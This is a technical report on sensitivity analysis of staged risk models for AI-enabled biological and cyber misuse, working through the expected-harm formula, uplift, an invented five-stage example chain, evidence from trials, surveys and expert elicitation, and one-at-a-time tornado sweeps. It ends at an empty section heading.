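# Sensitivity analysis of staged catastrophic-misuse risk models when most parameters are unmeasured

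## Staged models of catastrophic misuse and what a sensitivity analysis asks of them

A staged model of catastrophic misuse estimates how much harm attackers might do with a dangerous technology when there are few or no past cases to count. The analyst breaks an attack into the stages an attacker must complete and gives each stage a probability of success. The analyst then multiplies together these probabilities, the number of attempts per year and the harm one success would cause to estimate annual harm. Research groups have built such models since 2025 to estimate how much AI systems add to the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

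Sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs and ranks them by their effect on its output. Many inputs to engineering models are measured, but most inputs to models of catastrophic misuse are expert judgments or assumptions. A ranking of the stages in such a model may therefore reflect the world or only the assumptions.

### Why split a catastrophe into stages

There are almost no sophisticated biological attacks from which to estimate a frequency. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) put the modern base rate of successful attacks of this kind at effectively zero. They also note that nobody has observed a complete chain of stages succeed, and that any casualty figure is hypothetical. A record of zero is weak evidence about the size of a small risk, because it fits a catastrophe that happens once in a thousand years about as well as one that happens once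 in a hundred thousand.

Some stages are easier to study than the whole sequence. Evaluators can test whether an AI system answers planning questions correctly or can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. In cyber offence, they can also test a whole attack. Anterola and colleagues rely on a simulated corporate network where evaluators count how often an AI agent completes all 32 steps. Biology has no equivalent test. Its existing tests mostly cover the early stages, where the main barrier is a lack of information, and there is no agreed way to test what AI contributes to the late physical stages.

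Splitting the risk into stages replaces one question that nobody can answer with several, a few of which have partial answers. The rest are unmeasured parameters, meaning inputs that nobody has observed directly. Splitting helps with these too. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that experts judge narrow, self-contained questions more easily than one broad one, and that a stage-by-stage model shows where more research would most reduce the uncertainty.

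### The expected-harm formula

For a single type of attack with k stages, the formula is:

**Expected harm = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ × h**

N is the number of attempts per year, each p is a stage probability, and h is the harm per success, in deaths or in money. Murray and colleagues split N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI might draw in new attackers and let existing ones work faster. If there are several types of attack, the analyst adds up their expected harms.

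Each stage probability is the conditional probability that the stage succeeds given that every earlier stage has succeeded. The third probability, for example, describes only attackers who got through stages one and two, and they are probably more skilled and better funded than the typical would-be attacker. The product of these conditional probabilities is exact by the chain rule and, as Anterola and colleagues point out, does not require the stages to be independent. If an expert instead estimates each probability for the typical attacker, the product will usually be too low.

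Multiplication also assumes that every stage is required. Engineers call this an AND gate, and a model built only from AND gates is a chain model.

Expected harm is an average, so it doesn't distinguish a thousand incidents that cost a million dollars each from one that costs a billion. Anterola and colleagues warn against reading their cyber estimate as a forecast of any single billion-dollar incident, because most of the annual total comes from large numbers of small crimes.

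### From reactor safety to AI misuse

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this form of model to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. That study was the first to use event trees and fault trees on a large scale. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant, and branches forward through the successes and failures that might follow. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backward to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. A chain model is a very simple case of either one. It is a single path through an event tree on which any failure ends the attempt, or a fault tree with one AND gate.

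Staged risk models were extended from accidents to attacks well before the current interest in AI. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 biological agents by risk using a 17-stage event tree, an approach it said was based on reactor safety work. According to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, the probability of each path was the product of the conditional probabilities along it, and experts had to supply distributions for thousands of them. The model also treated attackers' decisions as random draws, an awkward assumption to carry over from reactors because attackers, unlike valves, choose when to act.

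Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, instead used a much simpler model, which has only a number of required steps and a population of many weak actors and a few powerful ones. When many steps are required, a successful attack probably comes from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

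The AI models follow the same pattern. Murray and colleagues set out a general method, which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied to nine kinds of cyberattack. Anterola and colleagues (2026) adapted the structure to biology but did not reach a risk estimate, because they considered the evidence too thin to give values for the number of attempts or the harm. Others leave the numbers out by design. For example, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps from hazard to harm as flowcharts without probabilities.

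### Baseline and uplift

The baseline is the estimated risk when attackers have no meaningful help from AI. Uplift is the change that AI assistance causes, either in one stage probability or in the total risk. To calculate total uplift, the analyst subtracts the baseline from the risk the formula gives with AI assistance. That assistance can increase the number of attempts, the probability of success at a stage, or the harm per successful attack.

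A "without AI" baseline needs a date or a definition. Murray and colleagues mean negligible or no use of language models. Anterola and colleagues, in their biological model, mean the time before generative AI became available. They also quote OpenAI's safety framework, which compares the company's models with the tools available in 2021. The same AI system can show a different uplift against each baseline, so an uplift figure means little unless its baseline is stated.

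Uplift multiplies across the stages of an attack, so if AI raises the probability of success at each of four stages by half, the probability that the whole attempt succeeds rises about fivefold (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5.1). *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper about a protein-design model, suggests that modest help at several stages is a realistic possibility. In its assessment, which it acknowledges is subjective, access to the model could make four of the seven steps in a biological attack easier. The paper adds that new technology sometimes lets an attacker bypass a step altogether, which in the formula means setting that stage's probability to 1.

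A common reassurance, which Anterola and colleagues state with several caveats, is that even very large uplift at the informational stages may not raise the overall chance of success by much, because AI helps most with information and the hard stages are physical. The arithmetic only partly supports this. Doubling any stage probability doubles the product, however small the other factors are. Help at an easy stage has a limited effect because no probability can exceed 1. If planning already succeeded 80% of the time without AI, perfect assistance would multiply the total by only 1.25. If it succeeded 1% of the time, AI could multiply the total by up to 100 without making any physical stage easier. The absolute risk might still be tiny, but the reassurance about uplift would no longer hold. It depends on a baseline value for the informational stages, which is itself a judgment.

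### The example chain

A five-stage example chain makes these points easier to check. Its numbers are invented and do not describe any real weapon, attacker or AI system.

| Stage | Median | Range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.8 | 0.64 to 1 | 1.56 |
| Acquire | 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4 |
| Build | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.0625 | 1.56 |
| Avoid detection | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.625 | 1.56 |
| Deliver | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.5 | 25 |

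The range runs from the lowest to the highest value the imaginary analyst finds plausible. The medians multiply to 0.0006, or six successes in ten thousand attempts. The product is about 0.00003 with every stage at its lowest value and about 0.012 with every stage at its highest, nearly 400 times as much.

In later calculations, each stage probability is log-uniform over its range, meaning that its logarithm is uniformly distributed. Intervals that span the same ratio are therefore equally likely. For the delivery stage, a value between 0.02 and 0.1 is as likely as one between 0.1 and 0.5, because each interval spans a factor of five. A uniform distribution would put the median at 0.26 and leave only a one-in-six chance of a value below 0.1. The log-uniform form suits an analyst who is unsure of the order of magnitude, but it is an assumption, and a different distribution over the same ranges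 would give different results.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Suppose the product were known to be exactly 0.0006 and attackers made ten attempts a year. The chain would produce one success every 167 years on average, and the probability of a decade with no success would be about 94%. Nobody could predict the year of a success, because it would depend on chance variation (aleatory uncertainty), which no study of the stages would remove.

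The ranges in the table represent lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. The delivery stage has some probability of success for a given kind of attacker, and the analyst does not know whether it is nearer 0.02 or 0.5. Better evidence could narrow this range.

Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to carry lack of knowledge about a model's inputs through to its output. A computer repeatedly draws a value for every input from its distribution and runs the formula, and the results form a distribution for the output. The 2006 bioterrorism model did this in two layers. It drew 500 event trees, each with probabilities sampled from the experts' distributions, and within each tree it sampled the consequences that could occur by chance. Murray and colleagues use a single layer in their general method. Each run draws the parameters and calculates the result directly, so all the spread in the output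 reflects what the experts do not know. Anterola and colleagues recommend the simulation but defer it, and their published figures are single values.

Drawing values for the five stages of the example chain independently gives a product with a median of 0.0006 and a mean of about 0.001. The mean is higher because a few high draws pull it up. Expected harm is an average, so the formula should use the mean. An analyst who multiplies the medians instead would understate expected harm by about 40%.

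### Which input is responsible?

Uncertainty analysis measures how widely a model's output varies, which for the example chain is the spread of products that the simulation produced. Sensitivity analysis looks for the inputs that cause that spread. Anterola and colleagues give a small example from their cyber model. They held most stages fixed and varied two late ones, one from 0.50 to 0.80 and the other from 0.70 to 0.95. The product ranged from about 0.05 to 0.12, around a central value of 0.084. This gives some idea of how much the product depends on those two stages, but not of how much it depends on the stages they held fixed.

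People who run these analyses usually want to find the bottleneck, and the word covers at least three different questions.

- **Which stage is least likely to succeed?** In the example chain this is building, at 0.05. Most attackers who get that far fail there.
- **Which stage is least known?** This is delivery, whose highest plausible value is 25 times its lowest. Building is the hardest stage in the chain, yet its range is among the narrowest, so further study of it would hardly narrow the answer.
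- **Which stage does AI change most?** The table cannot settle this. Its ranges describe doubt about one situation, whereas uplift is a difference between two situations, and measuring it takes a second set of values for attackers who have AI.

Published work uses "bottleneck" in more than one of these senses. Anterola and colleagues use it for stages with very low success probabilities, and propose a safety threshold that would require large uplift at those stages. Murray and colleagues use it for steps where defenders should concentrate their resources. They also report a resource-based definition from Rodriguez and colleagues, who studied AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2025 and counted any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources. None of these uses is wrong, but a stage can rank first by one criterion and last by another, so if a ranking does not name its criterion, readers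 may assume the wrong one.

The example chain does limit uplift, because no stage's probability can exceed 1. Measured from the medians, AI could multiply the probability of success by at most 1.25 at planning, 2 at avoiding detection, 3.3 at acquisition, 10 at delivery and 20 at building. The hardest stage has the most room for uplift. Whether AI would raise any of these probabilities is a separate empirical question, and the width of a range in the table is not evidence either way.

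## Where the numbers for each stage come from

The values in the example chain are invented, but an analyst modeling a real attack has to get values from somewhere. A few come from experiments. Others come from records of past attacks, AI systems' test scores or expert judgment, and some are round numbers the analyst picked because the formula needed one. Almost none of these sources gives a stage probability directly, so the analyst has to infer it from what was observed. Weaker evidence requires more steps of inference, and most of the bias enters in those steps.

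### A randomised trial in a laboratory

The best evidence on uplift comes from randomised trials, in which researchers assign people at random to work with or without AI and count how many in each group succeed. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so a difference too large to be explained by chance can be attributed to the AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone for four hours a day on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had an equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no protocols. One group of 76 could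 use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome, registered in advance, was completion of three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting completion by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

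Other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly on cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more of its members completed the step. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks. It estimates the uplift on a typical task of this kind at 1.42 times, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true value is above 1. This analysis was post hoc, so it deserves less weight than a preregistered one.

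A modeller can use the pooled interval as a multiplier. In the invented example chain, building succeeds 5% of the time without AI. The trial's multiplier raises that to 7.1%, with a plausible range of 3.7% to 13.1%. This range spans a factor of 3.5, compared with 1.56 for the baseline, so building, one of the better-known stages without AI, is much less well known once the attacker has it. The interval should not be cut off at 1, because AI help can also lower the chance of success. Models in the trial often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents, and a novice who follows bad advice can lose weeks.

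Applying the multiplier once for each task would overstate the uplift. Three tasks at 1.42 would give 2.9, but the same statistical model gives an uplift of 1.32 for the whole three-task sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A chain model needs the success rate among people who reached each stage, whereas the per-task rates count everyone in each group, including people who never attempted the task. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so any help with the cells already shows up in the virus result. Hong and colleagues warn that their design cannot cleanly isolate the effect on each task, partly because participants chose what to attempt and when.

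The interval applies only to novices using the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against reading it as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill at using them will improve. It doesn't cover trained biologists, who might gain more than novices because they can spot a bad answer, or less because they need less help. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants didn't have to hide or deliver anything, so the trial would inform only one of the five stages in the example chain, and not the one with the widest range.

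### Records of past attacks

Unlike laboratory trials, incident records show what real attackers did. An analyst who uses them has to assume that future attackers will resemble the ones on record.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. Righetti needed to estimate how long they keep trying, because a novice who gives up after a month is unlikely to succeed at anything difficult. Case studies of bomb plots and earlier biological crimes suggested that 37% to 64% of plotters persist for at least six months, and 5% to 45% for at least a year. Experts and forecasters in a separate survey estimated about 15% for six months and 5% for a year. Righetti assumed that the share still trying halves each time the duration doubles, which leaves 16% at six months and 8% at a year.

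The cases probably overstate persistence, because a plot enters the record only when it gets far enough for somebody to notice, and people who quickly lost interest are missing. Most of the data also concern guns and explosives, where plotters meet fewer technical setbacks. Rates of violence also change over time. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, so an average of the earlier years would have badly underestimated the later ones.

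Records are more useful for estimating the harm per success than for estimating the stages, but a few extreme events determine the harm estimate. Righetti uses natural epidemics to estimate deaths in a deliberate one. Most of the estimates he compares imply an average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. When he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages drop to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

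### Test scores as stand-ins

AI developers test their models on sets of biology questions, known as benchmarks, and record the share each model answers correctly. An attacker's probability of completing a stage also depends on their ability to ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the right one by hand.

In the trial, Hong and colleagues chose models with strong scores on relevant benchmarks, but participants who used them completed the core tasks no more often than those who didn't. The researchers suggest that benchmarks overstate how much a model will help novices, because experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and novices ask in plain words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

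Benchmarks are better at ruling danger out than at measuring it. If an AI system fails an easy test, it is probably safe, but a pass leaves the real danger unclear, as *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* points out. Developers can still take precautions after a pass without estimating a probability, but a chain model requires one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, for example, it switched on stricter safeguards as a precaution, citing the model's improving knowledge. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) starts from that decision.

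Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, try to estimate the chance of success at each step automatically from the step's wording. They ask a language model for instructions, split its answer into steps and convert each step into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. They then find the 20 nearest passages in a reference set drawn from benchmarks and other text, and infer the step's chance of success from the results for those passages. In the expected-harm formula, they use the average casualties in past attacks as the harm per success and assume 30 attempts a year, the number of mass murders they take from FBI data for 2017. For one chemical agent and a small open model with weakened safeguards, they get a success probability of 0.82% and expected casualties of about 19 per attempt and 568 a year.

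MOCET calculates these probabilities from the words of the instructions alone, so they are not measurements and would not change if a laboratory step became twice as hard. Kim and Potluri checked the method on benchmark questions, where it gave higher scores to correct answers than to incorrect ones, which is evidence that it can recognise correct text. They also asked two annotators with PhD-level training to judge the instructions independently. For the chemical agent, the annotators gave 0.5%, close to the automatic figure. For a biological agent, they gave 16.5%, while the method gave 1.18%. Kim and Potluri describe the score as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but the two biological figures differ by a factor of 14. The annotators were also estimating, so nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

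Kim and Potluri also report that a 10% deviation in the step probabilities changes the final score by only about 1%. Their derivation covers a narrow case, where a single average replaces several different step probabilities and the errors above and below it cancel. If a method instead rates every step 10% too high, the errors compound, and over 20 steps the product is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times too large. Wording could easily cause such errors, since instructions can read well and still fail in the lab.

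They argue that the score is still reliable for comparing safeguards because it always rises when the step probabilities rise. Multiplying the probabilities does have this effect, but no laboratory outcome in their study bears on whether the estimated probabilities rise when real attackers become more likely to succeed.

### Asking experts

For most stages there is no trial, no usable record and no relevant benchmark, so the analyst asks people. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities and ranges from them. One of the best documented is the IDEA protocol, whose letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, explain how to run it:

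1. The analyst recruits 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds. Seniority and publication record are poor guides to who will judge well.
2. Each expert investigates the question alone and answers privately. For a probability they give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. Asking for the extremes first keeps people from anchoring on their best guess.
3. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers under code names and leads a discussion of why they differ. The aim is to share evidence and clear up misreadings of the question, and nobody has to agree.
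4. Each expert answers again, privately, and the analyst averages the second set of answers.

Hemming and colleagues illustrate the value of the discussion with a question about the density of a starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts thought it was 0.5 or lower, but the remaining answer pulled the group average up to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14.

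The protocol was developed largely in ecology and biosecurity, and two of its practices cause problems with very small probabilities. The first is taking a plain average of the experts' answers. If three experts put a stage at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the average is 0.037, and nearly all of that comes from the highest answer. An analyst calculating expected harm has some reason to accept this, because the formula uses means, but averaging lets one outlying expert set the stage's value. Hemming and colleagues also cite a comparison across 73 elicitation studies in which averaging experts' limits did worse than fitting a distribution to each expert's answers and combining the distributions.

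The other difficulty arises when experts estimate a quantity rather than a single probability. They also state how confident they are in their range, and the analyst stretches all the ranges to a common level of confidence. Suppose an expert expects 100 of every 1,000 attempts at delivery to succeed, gives a range of 20 to 500 and is 60% confident in it. Stretching the range to 90% confidence multiplies each distance from the best guess by 1.5, which gives −20 to 700, and the analyst cuts the lower end off at zero. A lower limit of zero implies that delivery might never succeed, which the expert did not say, and a log-uniform distribution cannot start at zero. Stretching on a logarithmic scale would put the lower limit near 9, but the upper limit would exceed the maximum of 1,000.

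### Testing the experts

Averaging gives every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model instead weights experts by their performance on test questions, which the analyst mixes in with the real ones. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time, so a well-calibrated expert's ranges will contain it about nine times in ten. The analyst scores each expert on calibration and, separately, on how narrow the ranges are, because a range of 0 to 1 for a probability will always contain the truth. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but experts whose calibration falls below a threshold get no weight.

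The method depends on test questions that resemble the real ones. Nobody can score experts on past biological catastrophes, but the trial supplied questions closer to the real ones than usual. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were in: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions for the three core tasks in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

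| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The respondents were clearly wrong about what AI would add, but they may not have been far wrong about novices working without it. If the true completion rate without AI were 12%, a group of 76 would still produce five or fewer successes about one time in eleven. If the true rate with AI were 27%, a group of 77 would almost never produce as few as four.

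The virologists did worst despite knowing the work best, perhaps because people who learned a technique long ago forget how hard it was. Parry and colleagues treat the ranking cautiously because the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. All the questions also concern a single trial, so one shared misjudgment could account for most of the error. Medians can show bias, but measuring calibration in Cooke's sense requires checking how often people's ranges contained the true value.

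Selecting the most accurate forecasters changed the risk estimate little compared with the disagreement within the full sample. Parry and colleagues selected the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately across 12 questions, none of whom was a virologist. Their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 (one that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage) was 0.18%, against 0.3% for the full sample. The middle half of the full sample's answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. These figures include accidental releases, so they need adjusting before use in a model of misuse.

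After learning the results, 65 of the respondents estimated the outbreak risk again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small change given how surprising the results were. This may be because most of the risk depends on things the trial didn't test, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic. People may also be reluctant to abandon a number they have already given.

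An earlier study from the same institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters how AI might change the risk. The median expert put the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A test score does not measure real-world risk, so the experts had to judge how the one would affect the other. They estimated the total risk directly, so an analyst can compare their figure with the output of a staged model but cannot use it as the input for a single stage.

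Righetti also reports the survey's stage-level answers. The median respondent gave people with a science or engineering degree a 0.8% chance of making a known virus after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Weighted by how many would persist that long, these estimates average about 1%, compared with roughly 11% for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology. Individual answers spanned several orders of magnitude. Respondents split into two camps on whether a workable design for an epidemic virus exists. With such a split, the median can be far from almost everyone's answer, and Righetti gave the survey little weight on that question.

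### Language models as estimators

Analysts have begun to ask language models for some of these numbers. Righetti used an AI system to help judge how much effort the recorded behaviours of past attackers represented, and cyber risk researchers have compared language models' estimates with those of human experts. The models were trained on much the same literature the experts have read, so their estimates are not independent evidence, and agreement between a model and a panel may only mean that both drew on the same published guess. A hundred answers from one model can also cluster tightly and give a false impression of precision, because their spread mostly measures how consistent the model is rather than how uncertain the real quantity is.

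### Assumptions, and how far a measurement carries

The remaining numbers are assumptions, and some are easy to miss. An analyst who leaves a stage out of the chain is assuming that its probability is 1, and one who keeps a value the same when AI arrives is assuming an uplift of 1.

Righetti's work shows how much these matter, because he set out to convert a test result into a yearly risk. He imagines a future trial in which AI enables 10 percentage points more of the people with a science or engineering degree to make a known virus. He also supposes that a panel of judges rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. For each of three groups (biologists with doctorates, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else) he multiplies six inputs:

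**people with the means × laboratory success × operational success × share who try in a year × chance of an epidemic × deaths**

The annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.05% (90% range 0.15% to 12.75%), and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

The trial result changes only one of these numbers, raising laboratory success among people with science or engineering degrees from 1% to 11%. Righetti then doubles the figure for biologists to 40%, raises it tenfold for everyone else, and doubles the share of people outside the biologist group who would try, reasoning that a better chance of success would tempt more of them. Multiplying his central values gives a baseline of about 0.16%. The trial result alone takes this to about 0.47%, and the other adjustments take it to about 1.14%. So roughly two thirds of the increase comes from judgments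 about people and motives that the imagined trial would not have tested.

One assumption works in the opposite direction. The scenario includes an AI that helps with operations, yet operational success doesn't change. Righetti reasons that the few novices who get through the laboratory stage today are unusually capable. If AI carries many more through, their average ability falls, and he supposes that this roughly cancels the help. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it is a guess that the two effects are the same size. (His summary table labels this input as the share of people "caught or stopped", but his totals only work if it is the share who succeed.)

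Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate went from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to Righetti's own. They had read his reasoning and numbers first, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Righetti knowingly gave up some independence to get better-informed answers.

The real trial, which Righetti co-authored, did not reach his threshold. The AI group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the other group's, and a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 points, which excludes a gain of 10 points. The comparison is loose because his threshold is for an end-to-end procedure over three months, while the participants had eight weeks for separate, partly simplified tasks.

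A typical biological model mixes all of these sources. In the table below, "measured" means that somebody observed the quantity itself under conditions close to those in the model. "Proxied" means that somebody observed something else and the analyst used it as a substitute. "Elicited" inputs come from experts, and "assumed" inputs come from the analyst.

| Input | Usual source | Label |
|---|---|---|
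| People with relevant training | US education statistics, extended to the world | Measured in the US, proxied elsewhere |
| Share who would attempt an attack | Rates of other kinds of violence | Proxied |
| How long attackers persist | Past plots and expert surveys | Proxied and elicited |
| Planning | Benchmark scores and ratings of written plans | Proxied |
| Acquisition | Expert judgment | Elicited |
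| Building, by novices | Laboratory trial | Measured, for simplified tasks |
| Building, by trained biologists | Expert survey | Elicited |
| Avoiding detection | Expert judgment, checked against other plots | Elicited |
| Delivery | Expert judgment | Elicited |
| AI uplift at building, novices with mid-2025 models | Laboratory trial | Measured, with a wide interval |
| AI uplift at building, later models or trained people | Analyst's adjustment | Assumed |
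| AI uplift at acquisition, avoiding detection and delivery | Analyst's adjustment | Assumed |
| Harm per success | Natural epidemics or past attacks | Proxied |
| Shape of each distribution | Analyst's choice | Assumed |

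## Changing one stage at a time

The simplest way to rank a model's inputs is to move one of them, leave the rest alone and see how far the output shifts. A one-at-a-time sweep does this for each input in turn:

1. The analyst sets every input to its central value and calculates the output.
2. The analyst moves one input to its lowest plausible value, then to its highest, and records the output each time.
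3. The analyst returns that input to its central value and repeats step 2 for the next one.
4. The analyst draws a horizontal bar for each input, from its lower output to its higher one, and puts the longest bar at the top.

The bars taper towards the bottom, which is why the chart is called a tornado diagram. Five stages take eleven calculations. In the invented example chain, where the medians multiply to 0.0006, the bars are:

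| Stage | Product at lowest value | Product at highest value | Length of bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 0.00012 | 0.003 | 0.00288 |
| Acquire | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0009 |
| Plan | 0.00048 | 0.00075 | 0.00027 |
| Build | 0.00048 | 0.00075 | 0.00027 |
| Avoid detection | 0.00048 | 0.00075 | 0.00027 |

*A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026) uses tornado diagrams to rank the organisational barriers that keep small businesses from adopting stricter access controls. Its model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. The biggest barrier is being unable to hire a qualified security analyst, which moves the output between 0.612 and 0.748. An input can affect the output without having a bar in the diagram. Another barrier, "analysis paralysis", has no bar because the software attributed its influence to the causes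 behind it.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes similar sweeps for AI misuse. An analyst would vary the probabilities at the roots of the network, find which ones change the final risk most, and use them to set intermediate limits for AI development.

*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the tornado diagram in which every input moves by a fixed amount in either direction, rather than across its own range. If that amount is a fixed percentage, the diagram is useless for a chain model.

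### Every stage is equally sensitive

The probability that an attempt succeeds is P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ. Each stage probability appears in the product once, so raising any one of them by 1% multiplies P by 1.01. This holds however likely the stage is to succeed and wherever it comes in the sequence.

Calculus gives the same result. The proportional sensitivity of P to pᵢ, which economists call an elasticity, is the percentage change in P for a 1% change in pᵢ:

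**(pᵢ / P) × (∂P / ∂pᵢ) = (pᵢ / P) × (P / pᵢ) = 1**

For a single type of attack, the number of attempts and the harm per success also have an elasticity of 1, because the formula for expected harm multiplies by each of them.

If the analyst moves each stage of the example chain up and down by 10%, all five bars run from 0.00054 to 0.00066, so any ranking has to come from how far the analyst lets each stage move. In the table above, delivery comes first because its range spans a factor of 25, and acquisition comes second because its range spans a factor of 4. The analyst can see this from the ranges without running the model. The same is true of the two late stages that Anterola and colleagues varied in their cyber model. Their ranges span factors of 1.6 and 1.36, so the stage with the wider range must have the longer bar.

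Murray and colleagues expect finer-grained models to improve sensitivity analysis and help identify critical steps. In a chain, splitting a stage in two only adds another input with an elasticity of 1. A finer model helps if the analyst knows more about the pieces than about the whole, and that knowledge has to come from outside the model.

The stages tie only when each one's probability of success changes by the same proportion. Adding one percentage point to that probability raises the product by 20% at building and by 1.25% at planning. Cutting the probability of failure by 1% of its value raises the product by 19% at building and by 0.25% at planning. An analyst who describes AI assistance in percentage points, or in failures avoided, will therefore tend to rank the hardest stage first, even without new evidence about AI.

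The tie also limits what analysts can conclude from the stage with the lowest probability. A product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor, which in the example chain is the 0.05 probability for building. But the product is only 0.0006, so the risk could grow about 83-fold before reaching that bound, even if building became no easier.

### Three sweeps and three bottlenecks

The three senses of "bottleneck" from the start of this report correspond to three sweeps of the example chain. The analyst raises each stage to certainty in turn to find the one that holds attackers back most, and moves each across its range to find the one whose uncertainty matters most. Finding the stage that AI changes most requires assumptions about AI's effects. This example assumes that AI raises planning from 0.8 to 0.95, acquisition from 0.3 to 0.45 and building from 0.05 to 0.06, and leaves the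 other two stages unchanged. These values are invented, like the rest of the chain.

| Stage | Raised to certainty | Highest ÷ lowest across range | Assumed AI effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | × 1.25 | 1.56 | × 1.19 |
| Acquire | × 3.33 | 4 | × 1.5 |
| Build | **× 20** | 1.56 | × 1.2 |
| Avoid detection | × 2 | 1.56 | × 1 |
| Deliver | × 10 | **25** | × 1 |

Acquisition has the largest AI effect, so each sweep puts a different stage first.

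Together the three AI effects multiply the risk by 1.1875 × 1.5 × 1.2, or about 2.14. The analyst can divide this increase among the stages by taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

**ln 2.14 ≈ 0.172 (plan) + 0.405 (acquire) + 0.182 (build) = 0.760**

Acquisition accounts for 53% of the total, building for 24% and planning for 23%.

These shares depend entirely on the assumed effects, and modest changes to them would put another stage first. Building overtakes acquisition if its multiplier exceeds 1.5. With the pooled multiplier of 1.42 from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, acquisition still leads, with 44% against 38% for building. At the top of the trial's interval, 2.62, building has 63% and acquisition 26%. So even the best available measurement of uplift at one stage does not determine which stage AI changes most, and no trial has measured the effect on acquisition.

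Delivery's lead in the range sweep is more secure, as long as the ranges are right, because acquisition would need a range more than six times as wide to overtake it. But the sweep covers only the stages and leaves out the other inputs to expected harm. If the plausible number of attempts per year spanned a factor of 100, that input would outrank every stage.

### Importance measures from reliability engineering

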